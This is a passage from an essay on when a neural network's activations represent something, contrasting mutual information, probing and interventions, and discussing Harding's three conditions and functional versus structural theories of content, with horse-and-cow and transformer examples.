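Mutual information with *horse* is not enough for a layer to represent horses, because information is easy to preserve. If the original picture could be reconstructed from a layer's activations, that layer has exactly as much mutual information with *horse* as the picture itself. Even an untrained layer with random weights can meet this condition. Requiring the information to be easy to read is not enough either because, as Baker and colleagues point out, a system can leave readable information unused.

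Suppose a network classifies photographs, half of horses and half of cows. One of its units, a, is active for horses. Another unit, b, is active for photographs taken by day, which make up 80% of the horse photographs and 20% of the cow photographs. The network's answer depends only on a, so switching b off changes no answers. Unit b still has 0.193 nats of mutual information with the kind of animal, and a probe using only b would classify the animal correctly 80% of the time.

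Switching a unit off is an intervention, which tests what the activity does and not just what it goes with. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding combined the two kinds of test in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023). In outline, a pattern of activations represents a property if it meets three conditions:

- Information: the pattern carries information about the property, which a probe can detect.
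- Use: the network uses this information in its task, so removing it makes the network perform worse.
- Misrepresentation: the pattern can be wrong about an input. If a researcher replaces it with the pattern for a different value of the property, the network behaves as if the input had that value.

Unit b meets only the information condition, while unit a meets all three, because switching it off for a photograph of a horse makes the network output "cow".

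The regressions by Shai and colleagues are evidence that the activations carry information about the posterior. To test whether the network uses that information, one could train a transformer on the process that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit. After a single 0, it should predict another 0 with probability 1/3. A researcher could then change only the part of its activations that matches the posterior, setting it to its usual value after a single 1. If later layers use this part as a posterior, the probability should rise to 2/3, and a value halfway between the two should give 1/2. If the predictions followed this pattern, it would be hard to maintain that the activations only happen to match the posterior.

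Interventions can also mislead. If a researcher sets a unit to a value it never has in ordinary use, the network may fail simply because the change disrupts it. This was one worry about the experiments on error signals in Llama. Exchanging two naturally occurring patterns reduces this risk.

A more basic limit is that the researcher has to choose a property before applying Harding's conditions, and more than one property may satisfy them. If a state occurs for horses and for cows on dark nights, it carries information about *horse* and about *horse or cow on a dark night*. Under either description, removing the state harms performance, and producing it artificially in front of a cow in daylight leads to an error. Landau and Keren recommend examining how the rest of the network uses a state and how that use contributes to success or failure at the network's task. They think learning can give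 a network's states the functions they need to have content, even though networks have not evolved.

A network that predicts video might have an internal state that either a horse or a cow can cause on a dark night. When the state occurs, the network might confidently predict that switching on a lamp will reveal a horse. If the lamp reveals a cow, the prediction is wrong, and it is natural to say that the state misrepresented the animal. The network might instead predict a horse with 80% probability and a cow with 20%, matching how often each causes the state. Then *horse or cow on a dark night* better describes how the network uses the state. Neither the state's mutual information with horses nor an alignment score would distinguish these two cases.

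### When do different activations have different contents?

If an engineer doubles every number in a network's embeddings and halves every number in its unembeddings, all the scores stay the same, so the network gives the same answer to every possible input. On a functional theory, the content has not changed.

A linear change can alter which states are close together without changing the network's predictions. Suppose three pictures have the embeddings (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 3), so the second picture is the nearest neighbour of the first. If the engineer doubles the first number in each embedding and halves the first number in each unembedding, the second picture moves to (4, 0) and the third becomes the nearest. The predictions stay the same because the network uses only the products of embeddings and unembeddings, which haven't changed. On a structural theory, a representation has to exploit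 the likeness between its parts and their target, and this network never uses the distance between two embeddings. So the different distances don't imply different contents, unless another system uses them, such as a search engine that retrieves the most similar picture.

Networks A and B give almost the same answers on clear pictures, differing only in tiny probabilities. But network A has a state for "either a horse or a cow, equally likely, and almost certainly nothing else", and network B can't have one. If their states have content at all, network A can represent something that network B can't, even if nothing in the test data requires it.

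The bird classifiers differ in content for another reason. The teachers learned to report the crest attribute from their embeddings, so they used the information about the crest in them. A student trained on KL divergence classifies the birds the same way, but information about the crest is missing from its embedding or hard to read out. So only the teacher's embedding can plausibly be said to represent the crest.

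Identical activations can also have different contents. Suppose engineers train two copies of a transformer, starting from the same weights, on the same sequence of 0s and 1s. For one copy, the digits record whether a gate is open, and for the other, whether a pump is running. The two networks end up with the same weights and activations, and their predictions have the same KL divergence from the best possible predictions. If one network then controls the gate and the other the pump, then on a functional theory the same state is about a gate in one network and a pump in the other.
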